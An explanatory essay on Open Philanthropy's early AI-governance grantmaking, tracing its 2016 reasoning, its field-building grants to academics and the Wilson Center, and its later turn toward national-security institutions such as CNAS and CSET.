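# Why Open Philanthropy funded institutions and people in AI governance before it had policies to ask for

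## Open Philanthropy and its 2016 plan for AI policy

AI governance is the norms, laws, policies and institutions, public and private, that shape what AI does to society. Between about 2017 and 2021, the main private funder of governance work on catastrophic AI risk was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco. It mostly funded capacity building, which means paying for people, institutions, networks and credibility that can be useful later and aren't tied to one policy. Its grants supported research groups, scholarships, fellowships and think tanks, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which was founded with a 2019 grant. Funders can also pay groups to push for a policy proposal, meaning a specific action for a government or company to take, such as a licensing rule or an export control, but Open Philanthropy's staff said publicly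 that they did not yet know which policies would help. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, set out the first version of the reasoning for this approach in the spring of 2016.

### The funder and its donors

The money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. A 2018 profile, Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason*, put Moskovitz's fortune at about $14.3 billion at the end of 2017 and reported that the couple intended to give away nearly all of it before they die. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it relies on others to find grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces that arrangement to 2011, when the couple met GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded.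 The meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project to look for promising giving opportunities in any cause. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially other large funders. Tractability is whether a funder has a clear way to contribute to progress. A problem that nobody else funds usually has few organisations working on it, so a funder who picks neglected causes will repeatedly find little to fund.

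Many of the staff, including Karnofsky and Tuna, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to try to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members believe in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Nick Beckstead, who led much of Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risk, had written a doctoral thesis called *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary of the argument, even a very small cut in the risk of a global catastrophe has enormous expected value, because it could save countless people who do not exist yet. The founder of one nonprofit was not persuaded, and told the magazine that he worried more about a mother watching her child die of diarrhoea than about someone not yet born. But readers do not have to be longtermists to follow the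 2016 case for working on AI, because Karnofsky based much of it on what might happen within 20 years.

### Hits-based giving

In April 2016, a month before its main posts on AI, Open Philanthropy published *Hits-Based Giving*. The title refers to accepting that most grants will achieve little so long as a few achieve a great deal. Open Philanthropy was willing to back work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the expected value (the worth of each possible outcome times its probability, added up) was high enough. As an example, *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent exactly 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, a funder who goes by expected value should find them equally attractive.

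The evidence that such bets pay off was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick alone paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. The case closest to AI governance comes from the political scientist Steven Teles, who argued that conservative donors changed the American legal profession by funding long-term legal projects whose success they could not predict. Open Philanthropy conceded that survivorship bias might make these cases look like stronger evidence than they were. It also noted, in passing, that it had picked them for the size of their impact, regardless of whether that impact was good.

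The second caveat matters a lot in policy, because a policy grant can make the world worse, whereas the worst outcome in the worked example is that the money achieves nothing. Open Philanthropy told its grantmakers to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to move more cautiously where the worst case was bad. It did not quantify its concern about harmful grants until 2020. It thought requiring strong evidence beforehand would not solve the problem, because work that aims to influence policy is inherently hard to test.

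### Transformative AI and the 20-year estimate

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the technology he was worried about by its effects. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution (his own wording also allows the agricultural revolution as the yardstick). Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which any one of these would meet:

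- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size;
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of its wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre, advanced enough to drive such a transition by itself.

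None of these routes requires an AI that thinks like a person or is good at everything. The third could happen even if nothing went wrong with the AI, because a government with a sufficiently powerful surveillance system could be enough. This is one reason Open Philanthropy never saw the topic as purely technical.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called that figure moderately robust and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at no less than 1%. He first looked at surveys. In the one he thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that respondents were answering off the cuff, so he gave more weight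 to long discussions with three machine-learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Together with three others, they listed the core problems that AI had not yet solved. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error.

This is weak support for a numerical estimate, as Karnofsky more or less said himself. The three advisers were close friends of his, early in their careers and not a representative sample, and the conversations went largely undocumented. He did not expect the post to convince outsiders. But the plan did not depend on a precise figure. He wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area even without this estimate, though a lower priority. The 20-year window mattered because organisations and research fields take a long time to grow, so a donor whose main tool is helping them grow should treat something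 that might arrive in 20 years as urgent.

### Regulation as a danger of the work

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky's companion post of the same day, 6 May 2016, dealt with what a donor could do. He separated misuse risks, where authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seekers get hold of a very powerful technology, from accident risks, where a capable system pursues a badly specified goal in ways its makers fail to catch. Technical research could already begin to address accidents, but he had much less to propose for misuse. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to think through different scenarios for transformative AI, work out how governments, companies and researchers should react in each, and identify signs that one scenario was becoming more likely than another. They might start with nearer-term questions about surveillance and drones.

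He then explained why paying for this might backfire. He thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because the AI systems of the day posed few risks and did significant good, so slowing them down would do harm, and strict rules might push research underground or abroad. People paid to think and talk about misuse have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible, and that attention raises the odds that governments regulate too early.

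Karnofsky also believed that efforts to publicise AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage. He thought that AI researchers who opposed regulation, the people he most wanted to bring into the discussion, might become hostile to all of it.

Karnofsky still saw reason to fund work on AI policy because he thought AI was already getting attention, some of it exaggerated, and that premature regulation was therefore "a live risk" whatever Open Philanthropy did. If so, the useful comparison is between a debate with good analysis and one without it. He was interested in supporting institutions that could provide credible public analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against intervention.

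This argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. Karnofsky named no bill or agency that was about to regulate AI in 2016, so his claim that early regulation was a live risk rests on his impression of the mood. The people who would write the credible analysis would also be paid to think about misuse, so they may have the same incentive to sound the alarm. His best answer is that he proposed to give them secure, long-term funding, which would leave them with less need of headlines to win their next grant. Karnofsky did not make that connection in the post, and it would not help with a group whose leaders sincerely believed that early regulation was a good idea.

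Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a quick overview that GiveWell first published in August 2015, had already included a section on whether funding the field could lead to unwarranted or premature regulation. The staff wrote that it could, but guessed that the net effect would be to make such regulation less likely. They thought more careful work on policy options would make regulation more likely only where it turned out to be necessary. Governments might eventually regulate the field anyway, and the staff thought it would be better if they did so thoughtfully. Technical research seemed especially unlikely to lead to regulation, since visible concern among computer scientists might make outside rules look less necessary.

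In that 2015 overview, the staff also described the risks and policy options as "currently poorly understood" and concluded that advocating regulation would be premature. The same gap in knowledge dominates Open Philanthropy's later explanations, but in 2015 it was a reason not to campaign. In May 2016 Karnofsky feared that governments would act too soon, and he did not yet say that a shortage of good proposals was holding back his grantmaking. The preference for building capacity began partly as caution about regulation, and the argument about missing proposals came later.

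### Backing leaders and growing a field

The other part of that preference is older and unrelated to AI. In *How to Approach Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2013) reported a view he had picked up from Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt that political openings come at unpredictable times, so a donor should spend a decade or more strengthening organisations that will be ready when one comes. On this view, whether a given reform looks feasible today matters less than whether groups that share the donor's general outlook could be stronger. Karnofsky had also considered joining issues where change already looked imminent, and insisting on tangible results within about five years, as he understood the Pew Charitable Trusts to do. He found the long-term view the most articulate of the three.

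He also had doubts about it. Nobody at GiveWell had checked the case studies behind it, and long plans can produce a change other than the one the donor hoped for. He could imagine strengthening groups that agreed with him at the time but disagreed with him by the time they had influence. A month earlier, in the post *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics*, Karnofsky (2013) had warned that a donor on a controversial issue can win and still do more harm than good. But he also concluded that money often affects policy most strongly by slow and indirect routes. One of his examples was American health-care reform, where think tanks and advocacy groups had worked out the outlines of a plan long before a president took it up.

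A donor who cannot specify what a group should do in ten years' time is mostly deciding who will run it. Open Philanthropy's model for this was the Sandler Foundation, a funder with a small staff that had helped to start several large institutions. In a February 2015 post, Open Philanthropy described how Sandler staff held more than 30 conversations about John Podesta before backing him to start the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In 2006 they had the idea for the nonprofit newsroom that became ProPublica. They talked to 15 or 20 possible leaders and committed in earnest only after meeting Paul Steiger in May 2007. After vetting leaders this closely, the foundation preferred to give flexible money over many years and let the grantee choose the projects. Open Philanthropy did not plan to copy the whole model, partly because it doubted that it would find many leaders who shared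 its priorities, since these matched no common political platform.

By 2016 this had become a general claim about philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that steady, long-term support for fields and institutions as they grow is one of the things philanthropy is best placed to provide. He described this as slow work that means choosing groups largely for their leadership and mission "rather than immediate plans for impact". He noted that Open Philanthropy already favoured the same approach in immigration and macroeconomic policy.

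Karnofsky had an extra reason in the case of AI, which was that hardly anyone was qualified. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had long been sceptical of AI risk because so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He had guessed that the experts had good reasons they had not written down. He came to believe that no field, academic or otherwise, had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixed technical and social questions that no existing discipline covered. In the months before the May post, Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle and got 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior people at private labs. Most of these researchers had not spent significant time on the question, which was consistent with his view.

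So increasing the number of informed people became a goal in its own right. Karnofsky argued that even if the research Open Philanthropy funded turned out to be useless, the people who had done it would still be there when the problem became pressing. He expected to make grants for "pipeline building", such as fellowships. He wanted experts in AI and machine learning who also understood the risks deeply. The 2016 description did not include placing staff in government offices, which Open Philanthropy's fellowships did a few years later.

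He admitted that he saw few "shovel-ready" opportunities yet, meaning grants that staff could investigate and recommend quickly. Normally that would have counted against a cause, because Open Philanthropy had more money than staff time to spend it. He made an exception for AI, and described that year's bet on it as one of senior staff time more than money.

Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants in 2016, out of more than $100 million across all causes. About half, $5.56 million, went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Another $2.4 million went to a machine-learning institute in Montreal, about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom worked on strategic questions, and $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,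 a small technical group in Berkeley. Karnofsky described the year's AI grants as support for technical safety research in universities and for existing organisations.

Open Philanthropy also took up biosecurity because of catastrophic risk. The new programme officer for biosecurity started only in the middle of 2016, yet grants for the year came to a little over $21 million, of which $16 million went to a single established institution, the Center for Health Security. The list of AI grants includes no policy institution of that kind.

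## 2017 and 2018: small grants in search of a field

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, told an audience of effective altruists how that work was going. He divided the dangers of transformative AI into two groups. Misalignment risks come from AI systems that do not reliably do what their operators want. Strategic risks come from the way governments, companies and other powerful actors react to the prospect of transformative AI. Dewey had a fairly clear plan for getting people to work on misalignment, but no such plan for strategic risks.

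### Who could do the work

Dewey most wanted misalignment research on reward learning and reliability. Reward learning means getting an AI system to work out what people want by interacting with them, because most of what people care about is harder to measure than a bank balance. Reliability means making sure a system trained on a narrow range of situations doesn't behave very differently in new ones. Dewey thought machine-learning departments already had people with the right skills for both. The departments lacked professors who could host students on these topics, students who wanted to work on them, and workshops where they could all meet. Each of these depends on the others, so a donor can help by paying for all of them at once. Open Philanthropy made large grants to senior academics and planned a fellowship for PhD students, which started in 2018. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat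 (2018)*, Karnofsky told the philosopher Will MacAskill that he hoped to make it common knowledge among AI researchers that safety was a good career move.

Work on strategic risks had no equivalent of the machine-learning department. Dewey worried that countries or companies might race to build transformative AI, or even start a conflict before anyone had it, and that the winner might use it against most people's interests. Racing would also make accidents more likely, since developers would have less time and money for safety if they put more into speed. Advising on these questions required knowledge of geopolitics, machine learning, the history of technology policy and existing writing on AI risk. Dewey knew of no academic field whose members had all of that. "We're not really sure how to build this field," he said. He called the current activities "pretty scattered and experimental". Staff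 were talking to government groups, think tanks and companies, and making a few grants to see who would be productive.

The 2017 budget was lopsided in the same way. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* put that year's AI grants at about $40 million. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, received $30 million, and three technical safety grants took another $6.5 million, leaving roughly $3.5 million for everything else. The OpenAI grant is hard to classify, though, because Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in 2020, guessed that between 35% and 90% of it effectively supported governance work. Even the low end would be $10.5 million, about four times the academic governance grants of 2016 to 2018 combined.

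### The argument for building a field anyway

Dewey asked his audience to imagine two worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent much of their careers thinking about it. In the other, professionals have worked on the problem for years, criticised each other's work and thought specifically about how transformative AI could affect the long run. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second. Asked how this would prevent an arms race, he said he did not want people making up strategies in a last-minute panic, and that experts who had started early could give governments and companies detailed plans for coordinating. He did not think anyone could do this casually alongside another job, and he concluded that "since we don't know what to do", Open Philanthropy should develop the experts.

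He was open about how much he didn't know. Asked whether to slow AI down, he said that Open Philanthropy had no good way to do so, and that it was unclear whether slowing down would help, since much safety research needs fairly capable systems to work on. Asked whether AI labs should publish their work, he said that it depends on whether you fear a small group taking too much power, which favours openness, or a single hostile actor doing immense harm, which favours secrecy. He called this analysis shallow and wanted people to work through particular scenarios in detail.

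The comparison of two worlds is only partly convincing, because the worlds differ in more than the number of experts. A world with a mature field of AI strategy is probably also one where AI arrived later or governments took it seriously sooner, which may explain some of the better outcome. Dewey said of the technical field that if the problems turned out to be easier than expected, having built it would still be a pretty good result. That reassurance doesn't apply to strategy, because work on strategy could do harm. Karnofsky had warned a year earlier that people paid to think about misuse might bring on bad regulation, and strategists could also convince a government that AI is worth racing for.

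Dewey's timeline made AI strategy even harder to fund, because he judged grants by whether they would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years. A PhD student in machine learning could switch to safety research quickly, but nobody knew where to find students who could move into AI strategy as easily.

### Measuring a field

Dewey also argued that a funder can tell whether field building is working, by tracking the field's size and quality over time and seeing which grants helped it grow. By contrast, nobody can test several interventions on the long-term course of civilisation and keep the one that did best. He added that growth might not be the right strategy, but that it at least gave Open Philanthropy something to measure.

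For a grant to succeed, it has to enlarge the field, and the larger field has to improve what happens when transformative AI arrives. Counting researchers, papers and workshops tests only the first step. A flat count is useful because it shows the funder that the money failed, but even if the count rises, the funder still knows nothing about whether the larger field will improve the outcome.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, also from 2017, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser looked at fields that donors had tried to build, choosing them partly for their resemblance to work on AI risk. He found that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences and professorships, often work. His most thorough example is bioethics. Donors and other early funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on it between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, and they probably played a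 major part in transforming medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84% of schools did. This was a great success by Dewey's measure, but many doctors resented the bioethicists, who tended to be more cautious than they were about new medical techniques, and Muehlhauser noted that people still debate whether the change was good.

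Nanotechnology went wrong in a different way. Eric Drexler founded the field on the idea of tiny machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom. When the American government set up a national programme, it largely excluded him and funded more feasible chemistry and materials science. The number of nanotechnology researchers grew, but the question Drexler cared about got little attention. The same could easily happen to "AI policy", since a scholar can have a full career in it without ever considering transformative AI.

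Muehlhauser also described a 1980 report in which Michael Horowitz told conservative legal donors to stop funding activities that were easy to measure but ineffective, such as filing briefs in other people's court cases. These donors, whom Teles had written about, came to rely on their own judgement of the people they backed. Open Philanthropy also relied partly on such judgement. At an event in December 2017, Karnofsky said that staff recorded predictions when they made grants and had begun checking them (transcript in GiveWell 2018). By the end of that year they had finished an internal review of the AI grants. Predictions are a better check than headcount because they can cover quality, but they too mostly concern a grantee's next few years.

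### Disentanglement research

By 2017 the skill that people working on AI strategy were shortest of was what they called disentanglement research, which means turning a vague problem into questions that somebody can answer. "How should governments prepare for advanced AI?" is too vague for an economist or a lawyer to start on. A researcher might first separate the ways AI could develop, such as gradual improvement like that of industrial machinery or a sudden jump to systems that outdo people at nearly everything, and then ask what each policy would do in each case. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate might help if progress is gradual but be useless if it is sudden. This leaves narrower questions, about the speed of progress or the history of arms treaties, that ordinary specialists know how to research.

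Few people could do the first part. The field had no agreed concepts or methods to teach newcomers, and many clever people tried the work without making progress. Success in another discipline did not predict success here. The best sign that someone could do it was that they had already done it, as Nick Bostrom had, but the field was so small that few people had such a record. Money could do little to fix the shortage directly. The few research groups also lacked managers and administrators, so even a promising recruit might not have found a place to work.

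Many effective altruists concluded that most policy work would have to wait. A few recommendations seemed safe, such as funding safety research and avoiding an arms race, but nobody knew the best way to avoid an arms race. In the meantime, people who were not suited to disentanglement could build careers in government or elsewhere so that they would be ready to act once the direction was clear. Much of Open Philanthropy's later grantmaking followed the same reasoning.

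One objection is that the real shortage was of experience. What happens with AI depends a lot on how ministries, armies and companies behave, and a clever outsider who reasons about them from first principles will make mistakes that an insider would quickly spot. Another is that waiting leaves the early decisions to people who have thought less about the risks. Both objections favour getting people into institutions early, so they weaken the idea that research must come first more than they weaken the case for building capacity. The shortage of conceptual talent had also ended by 2025, when Karnofsky, by then at the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people no longer had to be "a conceptual self-starter" to help.

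### Hanson, UCLA and Dafoe

The first academic grant for governance went to Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had already done some disentangling. He proposed to work out the social consequences if human-level AI came from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with no single group in control. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* records $277,435 over three years from June 2016 for work that would ideally lead to a book. Most of the money was for people's time. Salaries and benefits made up about $230,000 of the original $264,525 budget, and Open Philanthropy added $12,910 in 2017 when the cost of releasing Hanson from teaching went up.

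Open Philanthropy wanted Hanson's analysis, and a model that others could follow for other scenarios, though it did not think his scenario was necessarily the most likely. He already had an outline before anyone offered him money, and would otherwise have moved on to something else. The main worry was that advanced AI might be very unlike other software, which would make the scenario a poor guide. That worry now looks well founded, since the leading systems have come from training large neural networks rather than from accumulating software packages. Open Philanthropy could still have learned from the grant whether one good scholar, left to work on one scenario, produces something others can use. Staff planned to ask Hanson about his research assistant and the book's progress, and to judge for themselves whether the work was insightful.

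In November 2016 Open Philanthropy made a smaller grant of $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for preliminary work on AI policy questions under Peter Eckersley. *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) bases the case for the grant on Eckersley's background in technology policy and advocacy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also supported the work of Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy.

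Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes the largest academic grant, a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017 to Edward Parson and Richard Re, who planned to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold workshops. The grant tested whether an established faculty could bring new people into the subject. It was more than five times the size of Hanson's, which had backed an idea he already had. The description names no particular question for the fellows to answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out who is good, but it makes the result hard to judge, because hiring two fellows and publishing papers would count as growth whether or not any of the papers helped.

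Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who studied the global politics of advanced AI, received two gifts totalling $299,320. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* dates them to July 2017. They paid for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £323,646 (about $430,000) to continue the work under him.

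This was the origin of the Centre for the Governance of AI, known as GovAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks and itself an Open Philanthropy grantee, also backed it. The institute's *Governance of AI Programme* lists a further $276,000 for Dafoe, on the grounds that managing AI safely will need institutions that do not exist yet and that academics had hardly studied how to design them. Dafoe's move suggests an answer to Dewey's question about where to base the field. Yale had a suitable professor, but Oxford had colleagues who already worked on transformative AI, and it was easier to move him than to build a group around him. Some of the people later moved on again. Brookings' author profile *Carrick Flynn* lists GovAI's founding assistant director as a research fellow at CSET.

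### The Wilson Center seminars

The Wilson Center, a non-partisan policy forum in Washington, had a different audience. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy began paying it to run in-depth seminars on AI policy. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in February 2020, with $368,440 over two years, saying that the seminars could inform decisions in Washington and help to "identify and empower influential experts". A funder who doesn't know who the good people are can see from a seminar series, but not from a research grant, which officials keep coming back and which speakers they listen to.

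Four months later Open Philanthropy added $496,540 for more seminars. A later grant of $2,023,322 paid for a training programme intended to give congressional staff and other policymakers better access to technical expertise.

Renewals are the best public evidence of what Open Philanthropy learned from these experiments. Dafoe's group and the Wilson Center both received more money, while Hanson and the UCLA team each appear only once in the list that Open Philanthropy published in 2020. UCLA's single entry may mean little, since its three-year project began in 2017 and had barely finished. Of the two groups that received more money, Dafoe's had gathered people who already cared about transformative AI, and the Wilson Center had the attention of people in government.

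## Why national-security institutions were chosen

Besides the Wilson Center, Open Philanthropy paid the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, to reach officials. In May 2018 CNAS published a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, on how militaries lose control of the technologies they build. Open Philanthropy had paid for the report and later paid Danzig to promote it. It also cited the report for its view of what was wrong with American security policy when explaining the 2019 grant that founded CSET.

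### Danzig's argument

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig accepted that the American military should pursue technological superiority over all potential adversaries. But he thought superiority was not the same as security, because some of the worst dangers do not start with an enemy's decision to attack.

New military technologies are often complex, and so opaque that even their operators cannot fully understand why they behave as they do. They are also too new to have a long record of failures, and they interact with other systems, including the other side's. Danzig concluded from the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems that such technologies will produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects (properties of a whole system that no single part has).

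His example of an emergent effect was the start of the First World War. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, describes how railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation let the great powers deploy huge armies quickly, which put pressure on each to move before the others were ready. Even if all the trains and telegraphs worked perfectly, the system would still push Europe towards war. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

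Danzig argued that deterrence, the usual justification for superiority, only works on people who are deciding whether to attack. It does not prevent a software fault or a misread radar signal.

Superiority also doesn't last, because other countries soon copy or steal new technology. Danzig expected many of them to have lower safety standards than the United States and less money to spend on safety. As more countries acquire powerful systems, those systems also interact in more ways. American progress therefore tends to raise the risk that somebody loses control. An accident abroad may also harm Americans, for example if a rival releases a pathogen or computer virus by mistake.

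Danzig did not think anyone could reliably estimate these risks, and he saw no way to eliminate them or even stop them from growing. He put little faith in keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine proposes. A commander who sees the battle only on a screen has no independent way to check what the computer reports. Breaking Defense gives the example of a Patriot missile battery whose computer mistook a British jet for a hostile target during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator did not act in time to override the decision to fire, and the jet's two crew members died.

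This is a strong argument that accidents will happen, but an official can't use it to decide how much superiority to give up to have fewer of them. Officials can't make that trade precisely if nobody can estimate the risk. Danzig mostly avoided the problem by recommending steps that a military could take while still trying to stay ahead.

### What he recommended

Danzig wanted the American military to assume that it would suffer accidents and sabotage, and to plan for them with some of the effort it puts into preparing for attacks. He also wanted engineers to design systems that fail safely and recover quickly. He had learned from insecure computer networks that fixing a technology after everyone depends on it is extremely expensive and perhaps impossible. In the interview he suggested built-in off switches, like the one in Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.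 He also wanted more use of red teams, outsiders whose job is to find ways a system could go wrong.

His most demanding recommendation was to help America's opponents control their own technology. He proposed agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. His model was nuclear arms control, which took laborious negotiation and had imperfect results. Still, there are nine nuclear powers today, far fewer than the dozens many experts expected in the 1960s.

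The report also reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny used as director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Before starting a programme, staff were to ask how long a major rival would take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, whether the United States would regret having developed it if it leaked, how foreign intelligence might misread the programme, and whether defences could be developed first. The checklist puts Danzig's advice in a form an agency can use when deciding what to build. Matheny later became the first director of CSET.

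People who make such decisions were at the report's launch in June 2018, where CNAS put Danzig on a panel with a programme manager from IARPA, an office director from DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency) and a retired vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three months later Open Philanthropy gave CNAS another $400,352, more than Robin Hanson's whole three-year research grant. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* describes the new CNAS grant as a renewal and expansion of the August 2017 grant that had let Danzig produce the report. He planned to keep presenting his ideas to American officials and to take them to security leaders abroad, which made sense because much of his argument is about other countries' accidents.

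### The stated reasons

Open Philanthropy gave its main reason for working with security officials in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It agreed with Danzig that people who make security and foreign policy often care too much about technological superiority. It believed that accidents were among the most important risks from advanced AI, as were emergent effects such as arms races and first strikes by a country afraid of losing its weapons if it waits. A single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse, so Open Philanthropy thought that officials who took them seriously could be especially important in reducing them.

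That is a reason to talk to the people who could do the most damage. But the evidence that those people had the wrong priorities was not independent, because it came from a report Open Philanthropy had paid for. The report does show that a respected former insider thought their priorities were wrong and was willing to defend that view in front of his peers.

When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the Wilson Center, $400,000 over two years, it called identifying and empowering influential experts "a key component of our AI policy grantmaking strategy". This explains why it funded institutions in Washington better than it explains why it chose ones that work on national security. In December 2020, Open Philanthropy said that it funded training and advice for governments and companies, especially on issues such as technology competition between great powers, and gave CSET and the Wilson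 Center as examples. Defence and foreign-policy officials mostly handle competition between great powers, so choosing that subject partly determined which officials the grants were meant to reach.

Helen Toner, who worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped to found its grantee CSET, gave another reason. In the interview *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), she said that there had been too little detailed analysis of what AI meant for national security and how the American government should respond. She thought that people could do a lot of good by raising slightly different considerations when decisions were being made. Her example, which she admitted was grandiose, was the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Bobby Kennedy reportedly influenced the decisions because he thought more about civilians than the others did.

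### Reasons one can infer

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any comparison of security institutions with alternatives such as regulators, congressional committees or state governments. The nearest thing is *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025 by one of its grantees, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It discusses the Defense Department alongside bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the bureau that controls exports of AI chips. It presents the Executive Office of the President as especially influential, because that office sets the agenda, proposes budgets and can act quickly in a crisis. This ranking came seven years after Open Philanthropy's 2018 decisions, so it is not evidence of the reasoning behind them.

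The rest of the case for security venues is inference. One likely attraction is that defence officials routinely plan for disasters that will probably never happen. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) observes that governments tend to invest less in long-term, speculative problems because they have to deal with pressing social ones. A funder worried about transformative AI might expect a better hearing from people who already prepare for nuclear war. Open Philanthropy's $250,000 grant to CNAS for a report on the strategic lessons of COVID-19 fits this idea.

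Danzig complained that the military plans for attacks but neglects accidents. He later gave an example in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* of how hard it can be to get the military to prepare even for an attack. In the 1990s he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, but some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine that would work against every biological threat.

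Bipartisan standing is another plausible reason. Open Philanthropy hired WestExec, a consultancy founded by former Obama administration officials, and the firm Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel, whose partners include Condoleezza Rice and Robert Gates, George W. Bush's secretaries of state and defence. In December 2020 it also praised a programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, which a Democratic and a Republican senator had introduced after hearing the findings of a foundation-funded study. But it cited the programme only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, and it never said it chose security institutions because both parties trusted them.

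The best-supported inference is that Open Philanthropy chose these institutions because they already help decide which technologies the government builds. Matheny's checklist would have been little use to an agency that did not start research programmes. Danzig addressed the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies when he advised designing for failure, and a think tank they already consult is a natural way to reach them. Open Philanthropy came close to giving this explanation when it wrote about the need for well-informed policymakers, but it did not say this was why it preferred security institutions to others.

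### Who received the 22 governance grants

The grants give some idea of how strong the preference was. The December 2020 list has 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made at least partly for AI governance, and marks 22 of them as more than 90% governance work. The table sorts those 22 by the host's main audience. CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and CISAC is Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation.

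| Type of host | Grants | 2016–2018 | 2019–2020 | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 | 2 | 8 | CNAS (four grants), CSET, CSIS, CISAC, RAND, WestExec, Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 1 | 2 | Wilson Center (three grants) |
| University | 6 | 4 | 2 | Oxford (two grants), George Mason, MIT, UCLA, Yale |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 3 | World Economic Forum, Andrew Lohn, scholarships |

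Some of these placements are debatable. CSIS and the firm Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel work on foreign policy as well as defence, but moving them to the foreign-policy row would leave the combined total for security and foreign policy at 13. CSET and CISAC are inside universities, and counting them as universities would still leave 11 of the 22 in security and foreign policy.

Open Philanthropy's grants shifted from universities toward security institutions after 2018. Up to that year, four of the seven grants went to universities. In 2019 and 2020, ten of the 15 went to security or foreign-policy institutions and only two to universities. By then Open Philanthropy had tried supporting individual professors and a law school, and had found an argument in Danzig's report for turning to security institutions.

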